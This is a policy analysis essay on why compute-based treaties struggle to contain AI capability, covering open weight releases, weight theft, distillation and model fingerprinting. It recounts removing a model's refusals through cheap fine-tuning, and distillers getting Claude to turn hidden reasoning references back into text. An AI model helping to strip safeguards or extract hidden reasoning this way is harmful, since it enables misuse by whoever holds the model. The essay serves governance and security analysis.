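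The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require anyone to declare a server with eight H200s. The chips count as about eight H100-equivalents, half the limit for unmonitored clusters, and their memory is just below the draft's limit of 1,280 GB.

Larger models would exceed the memory limit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the size of the Beijing company's latest model as 2.8 trillion weights. At a little over 4 bits per weight, the files take up 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, so copying them over the same line would take about three and a half hours. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run the model, but *Kimi K3*, a blog post from the chip rental company Vast.ai, puts the minimum at one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s. The figures probably differ because eight chips are enough to hold the model, while 64 can serve many customers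 efficiently.

### Open release

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then people in many countries had them.

Several companies now publish the weights of far stronger models on purpose. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reported that Moonshot released the weights in July 2026 for anyone to download and modify. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, the model ranked third on one widely used index of capability, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

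In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at three months, so the gap had not narrowed.

The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which don't always run them well. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyberattack skills at six to seven months. All these lags are short compared with the years a treaty would have to last.

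Open release is easy to detect, because the developer announces it. A government could forbid its companies to release models above some level of capability, and everyone would see a violation, but nobody could reverse it. The future of the gap therefore depends on the decisions of a few companies, and those decisions can change. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Meta moved away from open models after arguing strongly for them, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek's success.

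### Guarding the file

A developer that keeps its weights closed has to protect them from thieves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways of stealing weights and defines five levels of security. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states, even when stealing the weights is a top priority for them.

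No leading developer seems to be at Level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of it. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were between Levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on Level 4. This is one person's guess, because companies don't publish their levels. A determined intelligence agency could therefore probably steal most companies' weights today. Defences may improve, and in May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues drafted a first set of requirements for Level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

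The large size of model weights helps the defender, because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At one megabit a second, a terabyte takes 93 days to get out. A site that serves customers has to set the limit high enough for the model's replies to leave too. The group of 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart describe would send out about a megabyte of text a second. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of that traffic would need more than three years to extract a terabyte.

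Limits on transfer speed don't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so the developer also has to control physical access to the machines. More importantly for a treaty, security doesn't restrict the owner of the weights, so a government that owns a model can make as many copies as it likes in its own guarded facilities. Good security would help a treaty most by keeping a dangerous model from spreading beyond one party while the parties negotiated over it.

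### Changing a model that already exists

Someone who downloads or steals a model can change its behaviour through fine-tuning, a short period of further training on selected examples. Klyman and Piliero warned in 2024 that fine-tuning makes the usual safeguards easy and cheap to remove. Whoever has the model can train it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 70B with a single chip and less than $200.

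Further training takes little computation because the computation required rises with the amount of text. Meta trained that model on 2 trillion tokens. Training it on another 10 million, which is ample for removing refusals, takes 1/200,000 of the original computation, or about three hours on one H100.

Uranium is harder to convert to weapons use than an AI model. A state that has reactor fuel enriched to 4% still needs a centrifuge plant to turn it into weapons-grade material. A model may need no conversion because, as Klyman and Piliero note, the same model can help a chemist design a drug or a terrorist design a poison.

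### Training on another model's answers

Distillation spreads capability without anyone obtaining the weights. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use is contentious.

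In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The numbers were much larger by the autumn. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February:

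| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

The companies particularly wanted the reasoning Claude writes out before an answer. Anthropic hides this reasoning and returns only a reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

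Some of these exchanges may not have become training data. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and showing the customers Claude's answers. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the replies for training.

A joint warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied this and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models.

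Part of the agencies' account is careless. They write that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models by distilling American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. According to Interconnects, distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3, and the credit belongs to Moonshot's own engineering. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours export controls, so it isn't a neutral source either. Large-scale distillation almost certainly happened, but its contribution to any particular model is unclear.

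### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI reviewed the evidence, which it calls patchy, and guessed that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of frontier abilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, whose answers DeepSeek used to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
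|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger copy keeps most of R1's skill at mathematics, but the smallest gets less than half of R1's score in science. Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. For comparison, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Four billion tokens of text take up about 16 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Training a 32-billion-weight model on that text takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or a day and a half on 16 H100s. This is less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval.

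These figures weaken Anthropic's argument that chip restrictions limit distillation, at least for models of moderate size. The argument is stronger for the other stages of development. A developer first needs a good base model, and training Qwen2.5 took thousands of times more computation than the distillation. Epoch AI also expects developers to need a lot of reinforcement learning of their own, because imitation is probably not enough to produce broad reasoning ability.

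An inspector in a data centre would see little of this. The targeted company has better evidence because it sees the requests. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once. The company can then close the account or quietly give it worse answers. But developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes, and those conversations come from legitimate accounts.

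A more reliable defence is to restrict access to the model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. It may have missed some, but copiers need access to a model to collect its answers. Restricting access also means giving up most customers, which few businesses will do for long.

Distillation also does not copy the original model's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If the distilled model's developer then publishes its weights, anyone can use abilities that came from a closed American model.

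### Whether nuclear history has a parallel

Sastry and colleagues write that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of model weights. There are two candidates worth testing.

A leaked bomb design is useless without fissile material. Model weights also need hardware, but cloud companies rent out suitable servers for a few dozen dollars an hour. A person with moderate technical skill can have a downloaded model working the same day.

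Governments have also supplied fissile material to other countries. From the 1950s the United States provided highly enriched uranium to research reactors in dozens of countries, and it later persuaded many of them to return it. In 1994 American aircraft flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a plant in Kazakhstan, so Kazakhstan no longer had it. Uranium suppliers give up material that they can sometimes recover, but a developer who releases model weights keeps its own copy and cannot retrieve the others.

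The claim by Sastry and colleagues therefore holds up. Bacteria are a better parallel, because someone who receives a vial can grow more and pass them on while the original laboratory keeps its own. AI Frontiers adds that companies often profit from making their models widely available. No company has a commercial reason to do this with weapons-grade uranium.

### Recognising a copy

Inspectors who gain access to a suspicious model can often tell where it came from. Because training starts from random numbers, separately trained models have unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so an inspector who also has the original model can recognise a modified copy by comparing the two sets of weights. Someone hiding a copy can rearrange the model's internal units in a way that changes the file but not the answers. Researchers therefore look for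 statistical patterns, called fingerprints, that remain after the rearrangement.

A developer can also mark a model in advance by training it to give an odd answer to a secret question. Anyone who can put that question to a suspected copy can then test it without seeing the weights.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Other users noticed that it answered much like a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an early model.

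In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from an Alibaba model, citing statistical patterns in the weights. Huawei denied it. Inspectors would need to know how often unrelated models match by chance before basing an accusation on such a test.

Both models were public, so anyone could examine them. If a government runs a stolen model on its own servers and shows its answers only to its own staff, outsiders cannot test it. Fingerprinting also works poorly on distilled models, which contain none of the original weights. Inspectors can use a fingerprint to trace a copy to its source, but not to find out how many other copies exist.

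### What a limited number of chips can do

Each running copy of a model occupies hardware, so the number of chips someone has still limits how widely they can use the model, even if it doesn't limit who has the weights. A thief can store a million copies of the file cheaply, but would need a large data centre to run them all at once.

A server of eight H200s running a model like DeepSeek-V3 at 5% of the chips' top speed generates about 5,400 tokens a second. That is enough for about 100 copies, each generating text roughly ten times as fast as most people read.

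| Copies working at once | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 12 kW |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1.2 MW |
| 100,000 | 8,000 | 12 MW |
| 1 million | 80,000 | 120 MW |

Satellite images would probably reveal the operations in the last two rows, and a good register of chips would make it hard to secretly assemble enough of them to run the 10,000 copies in the second row. If inspectors under a treaty kept a good count of chips, a state with a stolen model would struggle to replace a large workforce with AI or run a huge automated research programme. Inspectors at declared data centres would still have to work out which model the chips were running.

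Many other harms need much less hardware than they seem to. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 false personas on dating apps. In two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages, an average of about two a second. At 100 tokens a message, writing them would take about 4% of the capacity of that eight-chip server. Even allowing for busy evenings and for the text the model has to process again before each reply, one server could probably handle the whole operation.

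Surveillance of written messages also takes little compute, because chips process text much faster than they generate it. If 100 million people each wrote 1,000 tokens a day, about 210 H100s running at 40% of top speed could process all of it, using about 0.3 MW. Video would take far more compute.

Some harms require only a few successful answers from a model. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 per release, about the price of renting an eight-chip server for two days. Getting advice on making a biological or chemical weapon would likewise take a handful of conversations, although the person asking would still have to do the laboratory work.

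Reaching a given level of capability also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, a home computer could be enough next year to cause a harm that requires a server today.
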